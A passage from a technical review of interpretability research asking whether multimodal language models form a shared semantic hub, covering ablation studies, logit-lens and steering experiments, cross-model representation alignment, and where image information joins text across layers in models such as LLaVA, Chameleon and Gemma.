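growth = (effect of removing the component without the main part) − (effect of removing it with the main part)

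An irrelevant unit scores zero and a backup scores above zero.

Compensation need not mean that there is a second copy, however. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the components that seem to step in were there all along, working against the main one. In their account, a component's contribution E depends on the strength λ of the main signal, which is 1 in the intact model and 0 when that signal is gone:

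E(λ) = own + γλ

If γ is negative, the component is a counterweight. Suppose the main component contributes 100 and a counterweight with no contribution of its own has γ = −30, so the total is 70. Removing the main component also removes the counterweight's −30, so the total falls by 70 instead of 100. No backup has compensated for the loss, although the smaller drop makes it look that way.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 neurons and other single directions in four language models. The contributions of 68 changed with the main signal in this way, and 52 of those were counterweights. On the sentence task in GPT-2 small, the law held for seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach, and all seven were counterweights. This challenges the usual description of such heads as backups that act only after a failure. On either reading, removing only the main component understates its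 importance.

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a possible case of duplication in the multimodal model Emu3. The researchers took the direction from the model's average image activity to its average text activity, and removed it while the model solved text-only problems. Removal hurt performance in two separate ranges of layers, 0 to 7 and 24 to 31. It affected the same spatial tasks in both, with a correlation of 0.97, which the researchers take as a sign of redundant copies. But if either copy were enough, as in network D, removing one should have done no harm. The result fits equally well with a single signal that both ranges depend on.

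Zhang and colleagues use the term "causal hub" for the layers where removing this direction most damages reasoning about text. The model may join modalities into a concept in different layers.

### What would each account predict?

If a model has a hub, damaging it should make the model worse at recognising a dog from a photograph, a bark or the word "dog". The model should still manage tasks that need no concepts, such as copying a word. If the code is only distributed, damage should affect one modality or one link between modalities, so the model might still identify a dog from a photograph but not from a bark.

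Damage that causes errors in every input modality is not enough to establish a hub, because most multimodal models answer in words. Damage to the parts that produce words would spoil every answer, even if the concept remained intact. Patients with semantic dementia also make mistakes when they draw or use objects, so their problem is not limited to speech. The equivalent test for a model would be a task with a non-verbal answer, such as generating a picture.

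A damaged hub should also lose fine distinctions before broad ones. Suppose a dog and a wolf differ in 10 of the hub's units, and a dog and a lorry differ in 80. If each unit contributes equal amounts of signal and independent noise, the signal-to-noise ratio is the square root of the number of differing units, which is about 3.2 for dog and wolf and 8.9 for dog and lorry. Losing half the units lowers these ratios to 2.2 and 6.3. If the model needs a ratio of 3 to tell two things apart, it will confuse dogs with wolves but not with lorries.

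This prediction holds only if similar concepts have overlapping patterns. If "dog" and "wolf" each had five units of their own, as "dog" has in network A, a lesion could remove "dog" completely and leave "wolf" untouched. An image encoder with overlapping patterns would also lose fine distinctions first, but only for images. Losing the same distinctions in every modality at the same stage of damage is a stronger sign of a hub.

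Hub theorists also expect a model with a hub to generalise between things that are alike in meaning but not in appearance. If it learns something new about bats from photographs, it should extend that knowledge to mice more readily than to birds. A model with only direct links between modalities should rely more on appearance and favour birds. Smith, Monaghan and Huettig (2013), in *An amodal shared resource model of language-mediated visual attention*, attribute the argument to Lambon Ralph and Karalyn Patterson, who hold that only a central hub can perform the non-linear computations that such generalisation requires.

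People are sensitive to similarity in both meaning and appearance. Smith and colleagues describe eye-tracking experiments in which people who hear "piano" look more at a trumpet than at unrelated objects, and people who hear "snake" look more at a rope. Their hub-and-spoke network reproduces both kinds of effect, so mistakes based on appearance are not evidence against a hub. In transformers, generalisation by meaning is only weak evidence for a hub, because almost every layer can perform non-linear computations. An image encoder trained on captions may also represent bats as similar to mice before any hub is involved.

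Finally, there should be no route around a hub, so blocking it should break the links between all modalities at once. If each pair of modalities has its own link instead, blocking the link from photographs to words should leave the link from barks to words intact. In the simulations that Jackson and colleagues describe, networks also learned worse concepts when they could bypass their hub.

Some theories lie between these extremes. *Conceptual grounding of language in action and perception* (2016) describes a simulated brain with four multimodal areas that connect directly to one another. As the network learns a word, a circuit forms across three of these areas and then grows into the fourth. Words for objects and words for actions develop circuits of similar strength in the same area. An area that responds equally to all kinds of concepts may therefore be one of several hubs, and losing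 it may do only partial damage.

### Where the comparison with the brain breaks down

The residual stream has no close counterpart in the hub-and-spoke theory. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it, so any layer can affect any later layer directly. Multiplying the earlier layer's output matrix by the later layer's input matrix gives the strength of their connection, however many layers lie between them.

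Every transformer therefore has a route around each of its layers before training begins. This route, the residual stream, carries everything forward, unlike the few shortcuts in Jackson and colleagues' simulations. Training could still produce a hub, but the architecture does not force information through one the way the wiring of Rogers and colleagues' network did.

All information in a transformer passes through the residual stream, so counting the stream itself as a hub would mean that every transformer has one, whether or not images and text have anything in common. Many kinds of information also have to share the stream's dimensions, so a concept is unlikely to have a part of the stream to itself. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

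A second difference from the brain is that a transformer uses the same weights at every position. A layer's neurons process each of the 576 image positions in LLaVA-1.5 and each text position separately, so one neuron has hundreds of activations at once, whereas an area of the brain has one state at a time. A neuron can respond to a dog at an image position and to the word "dog" at a text position even if no information has passed between the two. Such responses are evidence that the two modalities share a representation, but not that the model has combined the inputs. Lesions are also ambiguous, because switching off the neuron everywhere affects both modalities, while switching it off only at image positions leaves it working for text.

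Layers also overlap in function. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers from language models and swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72 to 95% of their prediction accuracy. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024), which tested skipping and reordering layers, suggests this is because the middle layers share a representation space that differs from that of the first and last few. A middle layer can therefore often process input meant for another middle layer. If a hub extends over ten such layers, deleting one may do little harm.

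The spokes are also harder to separate from the hub. Images and sounds usually have their own encoders, but text goes almost directly into the backbone, which is also the most likely location of a hub. In LLaVA, the backbone was a trained language model before it received any images. If damage to the backbone affects both images and text, that may be because the model has learned to process images with the same components it uses for language.

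Information also moves differently than in the hub-and-spoke theory, where the hub sends signals back to the spokes. In a multimodal model, the image encoder usually receives nothing back from the backbone. Within the backbone, a layer can influence only later layers until the model produces a token, which then becomes part of its input. So if an early layer responds to both pictures and words while the model processes its input, the response cannot be feedback from a deeper hub, which is harder to rule out in the brain.

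## Do inputs with the same meaning get similar representations across modalities?

Inside a multimodal model, the vector for a picture is more similar to the vector for its own caption than to those for other captions. The same is true of sounds and their labels. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence for a semantic hub. However, vision and language models trained separately also represent related things in related ways, and these models share no part that could be a hub.

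### Matched and mismatched pairs

One of the semantic hub hypothesis's two claims is that models represent related inputs of different kinds more similarly than unrelated ones. To test this, Wu and colleagues computed cosine similarities between representations in every layer and subtracted the average for mismatched pairs from the average for matched pairs. A difference above zero supports the claim.

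In a test with pictures, LLaVA and Chameleon processed 1,000 photographs with captions from the COCO dataset. In both models, matched pairs had more similar representations than mismatched pairs. Neither model's training rewarded this similarity directly, since both learned to predict the next token. But LLaVA may have inherited some of it, because its image encoder comes from CLIP, whose training did reward it. Chameleon has no such encoder, so it provides better evidence that next-token prediction is enough to produce the similarity.

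For sound, they used SALMONN, a language model with audio input, and 1,000 ten-second clips from the VGGSound dataset with labels such as "duck quacking". The representation of a clip was more similar to that of its own label than to those of other labels, mainly in the intermediate layers.

These tests are easy to pass because most mismatched captions describe quite different scenes. A model could pass by telling dogs from trains, even if it couldn't tell dogs from wolves.

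### Reading a vector as a word

The other claim is that a model trained mostly on English represents all kinds of input close to the corresponding English words. Wu and colleagues tested this with the logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A model normally turns only the vector after the last layer into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same step to the vector h<sub>ℓ</sub> after an earlier layer ℓ:

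p<sub>ℓ</sub>(v) = exp(o<sub>v</sub> · h<sub>ℓ</sub>) / Σ<sub>t</sub> exp(o<sub>t</sub> · h<sub>ℓ</sub>)

Here o<sub>v</sub> is the model's learned output vector for token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The most probable token is the one whose output vector has the largest dot product with h<sub>ℓ</sub>.

Wu and colleagues showed LLaVA plain red, green, blue and black pictures, which gave 2,304 patches. In the best intermediate layers, the nearest word in the whole vocabulary was the correct colour for just over 20% of patches, far above chance. In photographs, LLaVA's patches matched the name of the object they showed much better than a random object's name. Chameleon's patches did so in only one middle layer, and the difference was not statistically significant.

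The results for text were similar. English sentences and their Chinese translations had more similar vectors than unrelated sentences did. When Llama 3 processed Chinese text, the logit lens favoured the English word for what came next over the Chinese one from about layer 17 until just before the output. A mostly Chinese model showed the reverse. In arithmetic, the vector for "5+3" was closer to that for "two plus six" than to those for sums with a different value, so the similarity did not depend only on matching symbols. In Python code, after a comma in a list, Llama 2's middle layers favoured "and", as an English list might continue.

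The logit lens can miss a concept that a vector represents. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that information a model relies on later may never appear as a top-ranked token. The lens also tends to return the next word instead of the current one. In an example from *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), it returned "potato" for the word "couch" in a picture of printed text.

Krojer and colleagues instead compared image vectors with the vectors that words have within a sentence. They ran about 3 million captions through each language model, stored word vectors from several layers, and found the five nearest to each image patch's vector. GPT-5 then judged whether any of the five words fitted the picture. Across 15 models, at least one word fitted for 68% of patches, compared with 24% for the logit lens. The 68% is generous because the judge also accepted loosely related ideas and words for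 things elsewhere in the picture, but the same rules applied to both methods. The 20% for coloured patches therefore probably understates how often image vectors resemble words.

### Changing what a model sees or hears

A similarity might have no effect on a model's behaviour, so Wu and colleagues also tested whether inserting word vectors would change models' answers about pictures and sounds. They showed pictures with two colours to Chameleon and chose one colour to change. From a given layer onwards, they replaced the model's vectors at that colour's positions with the output vector for a new colour's name minus the output vector for the old colour's name. They then asked the model which two colours the picture contained.

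The second colour served as a control. If the inserted vector simply made the model more likely to produce the word "green", it could displace either colour in the answer. Wu and colleagues therefore counted a success only if the model named both the new colour and the untouched one. With the best starting layer, the model did so in over 80% of 48 cases. The test covered only four colours because Chameleon could not reliably recognise others.

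In the experiment with sound, Wu and colleagues played SALMONN 1,000 animal sounds and asked whether the animal was a mammal. At layer 13, they added a multiple of the new animal's output vector minus the original animal's, for example to turn a dog into a bird. Because the answer was "yes" or "no", the model had to make an inference and could not succeed by repeating the inserted word. As the multiple grew, the probability of "yes" fell when they replaced mammals with non-mammals, and rose when they did the reverse.

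These results show that later layers can use a word vector at an image or sound position as information about the picture or sound, but not that the model normally represents pictures this way. In Chameleon, word vectors changed the answers even though the logit lens found hardly any match between patches and object names. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so Chameleon may simply have processed the inserted vector as a word. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their edited input resembles half a picture and half a text, but note that Chameleon had never been given half a picture in training. They did not test whether the model needs the word-like part of its own image vectors, which would require removing that part.

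### Is a shared space a hub?

Wu and colleagues use "semantic hub" to mean the shared representation space, wherever it lies, which is a weaker claim than the one in neuroscience. MIT's news article about the study, *Like human brains, large language models reason about diverse data* (2025), goes further by comparing the first layers to the spokes and later layers to the hub. But some later findings suggest that the first layers are not purely modality-specific. Krojer and colleagues found that image vectors already resembled text vectors at the input to the language model, although the best matches were usually with text vectors from layers 8 to 16. Wu and colleagues compared representations within the same layer, which can miss such matches.

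In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) took the vector for a word in Google's Gemma 3 model and adjusted the pixels of a grey image until the image's vector pointed in a similar direction. They asked GPT-5 what the image showed. With vectors from the first layer and a hint such as "What animal is in the image?", GPT-5 recognised about half of the animals and 70% of the seasons. Without hints, it reliably recognised only animals. These figures are lower bounds, because a failure may only mean that the search for an image went wrong.

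A model can pass the similarity test without a hub. CLIP is the clearest example, because it is trained to give matching images and text similar representations, which is exactly what the test measures, yet its two encoders share no layers.

### Separately trained models

CLIP's encoders were trained together, but Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that even models trained separately become more alike as they improve. In their view, pictures and text are both projections of the same world, so good models of either will converge on the same statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

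Cosine similarity is of no use between two such models, because their vectors can have different lengths and their axes are unrelated. Huh and colleagues compared neighbours instead. For each picture, they found the k most similar pictures according to the vision model. For its caption, they found the k most similar captions according to the language model. If A<sub>i</sub> and B<sub>i</sub> are the two sets of neighbours for pair i, the score for n pairs is

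(1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> |A<sub>i</sub> ∩ B<sub>i</sub>| / k

On 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia, with k = 10, better language models agreed more closely with vision models, but the agreement was still limited. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 for the language model OpenLlama and DINOv2, a vision model trained without text. This means that an average of about 1.35 of the ten neighbours matched, compared with 0.1 expected by chance.

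Some separate models agree more closely than CLIP's own encoders. Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, compared DINOv2 with DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters. Their measure, information imbalance, takes each item's nearest neighbour in model X and finds its rank r among that item's neighbours in model Y. For N items,

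Δ(X → Y) = 2/(N − 1) · (average r)

A value near 0 means that X predicts the neighbours in Y very well, and a value of 1 means it does no better than chance. The value from DeepSeek-V3 to DINOv2 was about 0.10, compared with 0.25 for CLIP. With 1,000 items, these values correspond to average ranks of about 50 and 125. CLIP can read only short captions, but it also did worse on captions within its limit (0.18 against 0.11). In the opposite direction, from DINOv2 to DeepSeek-V3, the value was 0.30, so the separate models' advantage depends on the direction. CLIP's encoders are also more than a thousand times smaller than DeepSeek-V3.

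A word direction from one model can even change another model's answer. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, used the kind of word directions that Gurnee and colleagues computed in Claude. They took the direction for "elephant" minus the one for "dog" from a text-only Llama model, and rotated it to fit the image vectors of Qwen3-VL, using a rotation fitted on 1,446 other words. When they added the result to the image vectors for a photograph of a dog, Qwen3-VL answered "elephant".

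Qwen3-VL was trained on images and text together, so Murphy and Brostow also tested 19 image classifiers trained only to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. A rotated word direction raised the score of the matching category above almost all others, including for categories they had not used to fit the rotation. Using a word to steer how a model interprets an image therefore does not require a component that processes both text and images.

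Unlike the other results, Wu and colleagues' needed no rotation, because picture and word vectors within one model already use the same axes. But training a connector may be enough to make these vectors similar. Krojer and colleagues trained only the connector in nine of the models they studied, leaving the image encoder and language model unchanged. Most image vectors still resembled word vectors, even with DINOv2 as the encoder, and a purely linear connector worked about as well. Such a connector translates pictures into a code that the language model already has. It isn't a hub, because it processes only pictures. We also cannot tell from similar vectors alone whether the language model then uses the same components for both modalities.

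### How much do separate models agree?

Part of the apparent agreement comes from the way researchers measure it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some common measures give higher scores when vectors have more dimensions, even if the two models have nothing in common. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare, so the best pair is more likely to score highly by chance. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the pairing of inputs between models and counted only agreement above the level in the shuffled data. After this correction, overall similarity no longer clearly rose with model size, but agreement about which inputs are nearest neighbours remained.

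You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, reply that the overall measures also required distances to match. They instead linked all the items in each model with the shortest possible network and counted the links two models shared. This overlap generally grew with the models' capacity, even after the same correction, but it grew much less when linked items also had to be about equally far apart in both models. Vision and language models thus seem more alike in which things they relate than in how closely they relate them.

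Vision and language models also agree mainly on broad categories. When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of pictures and captions from 1,024 to 15 million, every item had much closer neighbours, and the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The score remained stable when they counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten. For a picture of a car, a vision model might find cars in the same pose, while a language model finds captions about the same make. Two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on large collections. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words.

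Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer follow the original trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute much of this to poor captions. With detailed captions written by people, language models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge also agreed more with a vision model (correlation 0.66). The correlation was still 0.59 after they cut the captions to a tenth of their length, so quality mattered more than length. Agreement did not rise significantly with skill at mathematics. However, Herbst and colleagues compared ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so their results concern the same broad level of similarity.

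In the same study, the best pairs of separate vision and language models scored above 0.3, more than CLIP but less than a recent Qwen model trained to match pictures with text. Pairs within one modality reached about 0.5. About 100 dimensions captured most of the agreement between pictures and text, although the language models' vectors had 1,536 to 5,120. Comparing whole vectors can therefore hide a concept that two inputs share, because much of each vector represents other things.

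*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) offers a reason the agreement is only partial. JEPAs learn by predicting the representation of one view of an input from another view. The paper proves that JEPAs trained separately on two modalities learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if both modalities depict the same world and the paired views relate the same states of it. Next-token prediction does not train on such pairs. A JEPA text encoder with 109 million parameters agreed with vision models better than language models 660 times its size did.

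There is less evidence about sound. Koepke and colleagues compared a language model with an audio encoder on up to 100,000 recordings, and agreement between the two models' nearest neighbours again fell as the collection grew. Agreement with the audio encoder was no higher for stronger language models than for weaker ones, possibly because the recordings' captions were so brief.

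## In which layers does information from images join the text?

A picture and its caption can have similar representations even when no information has passed between them, as in the separately trained models. To find where a multimodal model combines image and text information, researchers cut the connections between image and text positions in chosen layers and measure how much worse the model's answers become.

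### Attention knockout and layer skipping

Attention knockout blocks attention from text positions to image positions. It changes the raw scores A<sub>ij</sub> for the match between query i and key j, which the model turns into attention weights:

α<sub>ij</sub> = exp(A<sub>ij</sub>) / Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(A<sub>ik</sub>)

Researchers set A<sub>ij</sub> to −∞ wherever i is a text position and j is an image position. Since exp(−∞) is 0, the text position takes in nothing from the image positions in that layer, and its other weights increase so that they still sum to 1. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) points out that the intervention leaves everything the model computed before it unchanged. A text position that has already taken in information about a dog therefore keeps it and can pass it on to other text positions. Blocking this attention in a late layer thus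 shows only what that layer still adds.

Layer skipping also stops the model from processing the image. Researchers apply attention knockout across a range of layers and copy the image vectors from the start of the range to its end. If skipping a range harms performance but knockout alone does not, those layers must be processing only the image.

In *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, Palacios, Basile and colleagues applied both methods to six models and a related method to a seventh. They scored the results on a scale where 1 is the intact model and 0 is a model that receives no image. Skipping the first six layers left every model above 0.9, and scores fell to 0 only when the skipped range covered about half of the network. When they skipped five layers at a time, scores fell most around layer 8 in LLaVA-1.5, layer 12 in InternVL2 and layer 16 in the newer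 LLaVA-OneVision-1.5. Skipping the first or last five layers made no difference.

For text, by contrast, skipping just a few early layers reduced performance on language tasks to near chance, probably because these layers assemble words from their pieces. An image encoder has already done comparable work before the image reaches the backbone.

In the smaller LLaVA-OneVision model, knockout in layers 6 to 12 did no harm, but skipping those layers did. This model therefore seems to process the image separately for several layers before information from it joins the text. LLaVA-1.5 processes the image and combines it with the text at the same time.

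### When do a picture and its caption have the same effect?

Palacios and colleagues also compared two versions of the same question, one with a photograph and one with a caption in its place. They took the vector at the last position of each prompt, just before the answer. They then compared the two versions using information imbalance, which Acevedo and colleagues had used for separate models. Lower values mean a better match. After training on images, the two versions matched best in the middle layers.

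In a third test, the models sorted pictures into ten classes, with the answer letters shuffled so that "dog" might be A in one prompt and C in the next. The researchers checked how many of the 30 nearest neighbours of each prompt's vector came from prompts showing the same class. The share was about 90% at the best layer but fell below 40% in later layers, as the vectors regrouped by answer letter.

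| Model | Layers in backbone | Largest loss from skipping | Neighbours share a class most often | Photograph and caption prompts match best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion parameters) | 32 | Around layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layers 6–13 |
| InternVL2 (8 billion) | 32 | Around layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layers 8–13 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 (4 billion) | 36 | Around layer 16 | Layer 20 | Layers 16–22 |

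In all three models, the class is clearest about four layers after the point where skipping does the most damage. This is consistent with the text positions first receiving information from the image and then computing the class from it.

However, these vectors all come from the last position. At the image positions of LLaVA-1.5, the match with captions was best in the late layers, where the imbalance was 0.14, compared with 0.33 in the middle layers. The layers where the modalities seem to meet therefore depend on which positions researchers examine.

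### Is the joining confined to the middle layers?

Palacios and colleagues conclude that integration is localised. They tested this by repeating the second stage of training, in which a model learns to answer questions about pictures, but changing only the weights of the connector and a middle band of backbone layers. For comparison, they trained another copy, changing the connector and every backbone layer outside that band.

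| | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Middle band | Layers 6–16 (11 of 32, or 34%) | Layers 8–25 (18 of 36, or 50%) |
| Score after training only the band | 98.9% of full training | 100.4% of full training |
| Score after training all other layers | 93.7% of full training | 98.0% of full training |

Training 11 middle layers of LLaVA-1.5 gave better results than training the other 21, so the position of the trained layers matters. In tests that trained windows of eight layers, the best windows largely overlapped with those 11. The middle layers' advantage was greater on tasks that depend heavily on the picture.

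The scores also understate the gap. LLaVA-1.5 gets about half its normal score on these benchmarks without any picture, because it can guess many of the answers. Training only the band lost about 2% of the points that the pictures add, and training only the other layers lost about an eighth.

But a band that covers a third or half of the network is localised only in a loose sense. Training also gave most of its benefit when the band was left unchanged, especially in LLaVA-OneVision. The experiment shows which layers need training, and those may not be the layers that join the modalities. Every layer still runs in both copies, and a layer that could already handle image vectors would not need to change.

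The seventh model, Llama 3.2 Vision with 90 billion parameters, provides stronger evidence. It receives information from pictures only through its cross-attention layers, so switching these off blocks that information completely. The model reached 103.5% of its normal score with only the cross-attention layers between layers 10 and 65 switched on, and 39.5% with only the others. This model therefore needs to receive the picture in its middle layers to keep its normal score, but a range of 56 layers is too wide to identify a single point where image and text information meet.

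When a model supplies the image to the backbone layer by layer, the image vectors may never come to resemble text. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) compared two designs of this kind with models that place image tokens in the prompt. Image tokens in the prompt gradually moved towards the text vectors, while the image vectors in the other two designs stayed apart from the text at every depth. The comparison used only three dimensions of the vectors, so it could have missed similarities in the rest.

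In *Where Does Vision Meet Language?*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) tested which layers use image information by setting the image vectors to zero at one layer at a time in seven models. Accuracy dropped sharply when they did this at a few layers, mostly among the first 20. In four of the models, including LLaVA-1.5, it dropped again at a much later layer, such as layer 29. Song and colleagues compare this later use of the image to a person glancing back at a picture before answering.

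This late drop conflicts with the layer-skipping results, in which LLaVA-1.5 did not need the picture in its last layers. Zeroing the picture at layer 20 also did little harm, even though this would remove it from layer 29 too if the zeros carry over to later layers. The drop at layer 29 may therefore come from the model receiving unnatural vectors rather than from the loss of the picture.

*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) blocked attention to the image tokens that showed a particular object, four layers at a time. In LLaVA models, this significantly reduced performance in the early to middle layers but had almost no effect in later ones. The researchers conclude that information about the object builds up over several layers.

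### Does PaliGemma join the two only at the end?

By contrast, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) argue in *Process then Retrieve* that PaliGemma, a Google model with 3 billion parameters and 18 layers, processes the text first and retrieves information from the picture only in its last layers. At the last position, the average attention to an image token was between 0.0002 and 0.0009 in most layers and rose to 0.0013 near the final layer. A text token received about 0.005 throughout.

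These are averages per token, however, and the paper reports 1,024 image tokens. Even at 0.0002 each, the image would receive a fifth of all attention. At the reported peak it would receive 1.3 times the total, which is impossible, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. The figures therefore do not show that text positions do not attend to the image until the end. In Qwen2-VL, which the researchers also tested, text positions attended more to the average image token (0.0032) than to the average text token (0.0012).

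Attention is also a poor measure of what a model uses. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) found in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* that some image tokens in LLaVA-1.5 receive a lot of attention whatever the picture shows. Removing them did not lower the model's average score.

The interventions in PaliGemma do not clearly support late joining either. Shanbhag and colleagues copied activations from layers 2–4 into the last layers, 15–17, and measured the change in the model's predictions with the KL divergence, which is 0 when nothing changes. The divergence was 34.2 when they copied at the text positions and 0.2 at the image positions. Either the image vectors barely change between those layers, or the last layers no longer use them. Copying the early image vectors into the middle layers had a larger effect, 0.9, which suggests that the image matters more there than in the last layers.

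They also switched off the attention heads that attended most to the picture. With 20 heads off, the share of captions that another AI model judged accurate fell from 83% to 66%, while the figure for answers to questions stayed at 68%. These tests used only 100 to 200 samples and left the rest of the attention between image and text in place. PaliGemma may still differ from the other models, but blocking the attention between image and text layer by layer would be a much better test.

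### Why can image vectors skip the early layers?

Krojer and colleagues found that image vectors entering the backbone resemble word vectors from the middle layers more than those from the first. Fan and colleagues suggest that such vectors change little in the early layers because they are long. In LLaVA-1.5, image vectors are much longer than text vectors when they enter the backbone, and adding a layer's output changes the direction of a long vector less. For example, adding a vector of length 1 at a right angle turns another vector of length 1 by 45 degrees, but one of length 10 by only about 6 degrees.

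When the researchers shrank the image vectors to a hundredth of their length, the early layers changed them about as much as they change text, and the model performed worse on images. They then retrained the model with images entering at later layers. Its average score was 52.7 with the normal design, 53.3 when images entered at layer 5, and 51.3 at layer 10. The early layers are unnecessary for images and may even do slight harm.

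The experiments also show that some tasks depend little on processing at the image positions. Fan and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 without attention between image tokens. Its score on general questions stayed at 58.7, but its score for finding objects in a picture fell from 54.0 to 37.2. Without feed-forward processing of image tokens, it scored 57.8 on general questions and 50.6 on finding objects. A neuron that responds to dogs at the image positions may therefore contribute little to naming the dog, since the model can do most of the necessary processing at the text positions. But retraining may have taught the model to compensate for the missing parts, so these results do not show how much the original model used them.

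### What happens without an encoder?

Some recent models have no image or audio encoder, so their early layers receive something close to raw data. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) examines two of them, Google's Gemma-4 12B (48 layers) and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling-Small (42 layers). Gemma-4 cuts sound into 40-millisecond windows and images into patches of 48 by 48 pixels, then turns each window or patch into a token with a single linear step.

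The researchers gave Gemma-4 the same recordings of speech with different pictures and texts. If the model mixed modalities from the start, the audio vectors should have changed with the context. They compared the audio vectors across contexts using CKA, a similarity score that is 1 when two sets of vectors have the same geometry. The score stayed well above 0.9 for the first 12 layers and then fell gradually until the last layer. The accompanying text also hardly affected the image vectors until layer 12.

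Before that point, the early layers behaved much like a speech encoder. The vectors at layer 3 closely matched the strength of the sound in different frequency bands. Speech sounds were clearest at layer 8 and words at layer 9, and information about the whole sentence's meaning increased from layer 10.

Harwath and colleagues then tested whether the models needed the modalities to interact any earlier. Using 1,142 questions that require both a picture and a recording, they ran the picture, recording and question through the first layers separately, then let the remaining layers process the resulting vectors together. Accuracy stayed near normal if joint processing began by layer 12. When it began later, accuracy eventually fell from 40.4% to the chance level of 25% in Gemma-4, and from 43.8% to about 37% in Inkling-Small. The normal scores are not far above chance, so the test could have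 missed a small benefit of earlier interaction.

This order, with separate processing first and joint processing later, resembles the hub-and-spoke theory, although the architecture doesn't require it. But the same weights in the first 12 layers process pictures, sound and text, so the spokes are not separate parts of the model. In Gemma-4, the mixing also extends over the remaining three quarters of the network.

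In Inkling-Small, unusually, the image and audio vectors change little with the context even in later layers, but the vectors of the tokens that mark boundaries between modalities change sharply after layer 12. Most of the joint information may therefore be in a few positions. Averaging over all image tokens would miss this kind of localisation. So far the only evidence is a comparison of vectors. Blocking attention to the boundary tokens would show whether information has to pass through them.

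### "Causal hubs" for spatial reasoning

Zhang and colleagues looked for causal hubs in ten versions of multimodal models, including Emu3. They removed some or all of the direction between the average image and text vectors while each model worked on text problems. Removing it at layer 5 of the smaller Chameleon model lowered accuracy by 27.6 percentage points on problems about following directions, but raised it by 5.6 points on logic problems. Removing the same direction had almost no effect in LLaMA-7B, a comparable text-only model, so Chameleon probably acquired this dependence through training on images.

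The layers where removal did the most selective damage varied widely between models. In most versions of Qwen3-VL, they fell within layers 3 to 8. In Liquid, a language model that later learned to handle images, the damage was most selective at layer 27. In BAGEL and Janus-Pro, which also generate pictures, it was most selective between layers 21 and 28. In the larger Chameleon model, removal did selective damage in layers 12 to 23 and 36 to 47, but not in the layers between.

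The researchers had computed the direction for the two regions in Emu3 from random image tokens. When they used real photographs instead, removing the direction still had a selective effect in the early layers but not in the late ones, so the case for a second copy is weak.

A classifier can also detect information in a layer that the model does not appear to use there. In the part of BAGEL that handles image understanding, a simple classifier distinguished spatial problems from logic problems with 73% accuracy, based on the position of vectors along the image–text direction. Yet removing this direction did not selectively harm spatial reasoning.

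These experiments concern spatial reasoning in text, so they don't test the binding of object concepts, such as whether a model connects a photograph of a dog with the word "dog". The link to images is also uncertain in some models, because the direction from a multimodal Qwen model also selectively harmed spatial reasoning in a related Qwen model trained only on text.

### Does the best layer depend on the concept?

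In *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026) compared four types of concept. For each concept, they used 100 pairs of pictures, such as a scene with a cat and the same scene without one. They computed the average difference between the paired pictures' vectors at the last position and added it to the vectors for other inputs, one layer at a time. They then checked whether the model mentioned the concept.

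In two sizes of Gemma 3, with 4 and 27 billion parameters, they recorded the layer where each intervention brought the answer closest in meaning to the added concept:

- For objects and animals, which they call entities, there were two peaks, one in the middle layers and one at the end.
- For visual styles such as "cartoon", the best layers were spread over most of the network.
- For emotions, the best layers were mainly in the middle.
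- For abstract concepts such as "justice", they were mostly near the end.

The pattern was similar in both sizes of Gemma 3 but differed in other model families, so these depths are not general properties of the concepts.

Deng and colleagues also conclude that entities are localised and abstract concepts distributed, but their results depend on how the effect is measured. They measured how evenly an effect was spread over the layers with an index that runs from 0 (one layer accounts for all of it) to 1 (every layer has the same effect). When they counted how often the model named the concept, the average index over six models was 0.07 for entities, 0.34 for styles and emotions, and 0.43 for abstract concepts. When they measured how close the answers were in meaning to the concept, all four types scored between 0.02 and 0.05, so all looked localised. When they measured the rise in the raw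 score of the concept's name, all four had an index of at least 0.90, so all looked distributed.

The layer where adding a concept works best may also differ from the layer where the model normally forms it. Near the end of the network, the added vector can directly raise the probability of a word, which may explain the late peak for entities. The researchers computed these vectors only from pictures, so the results do not show whether the word "cat" would produce the same vector at the same depth as a picture of a cat.

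### One hub, several, or a gradual process?

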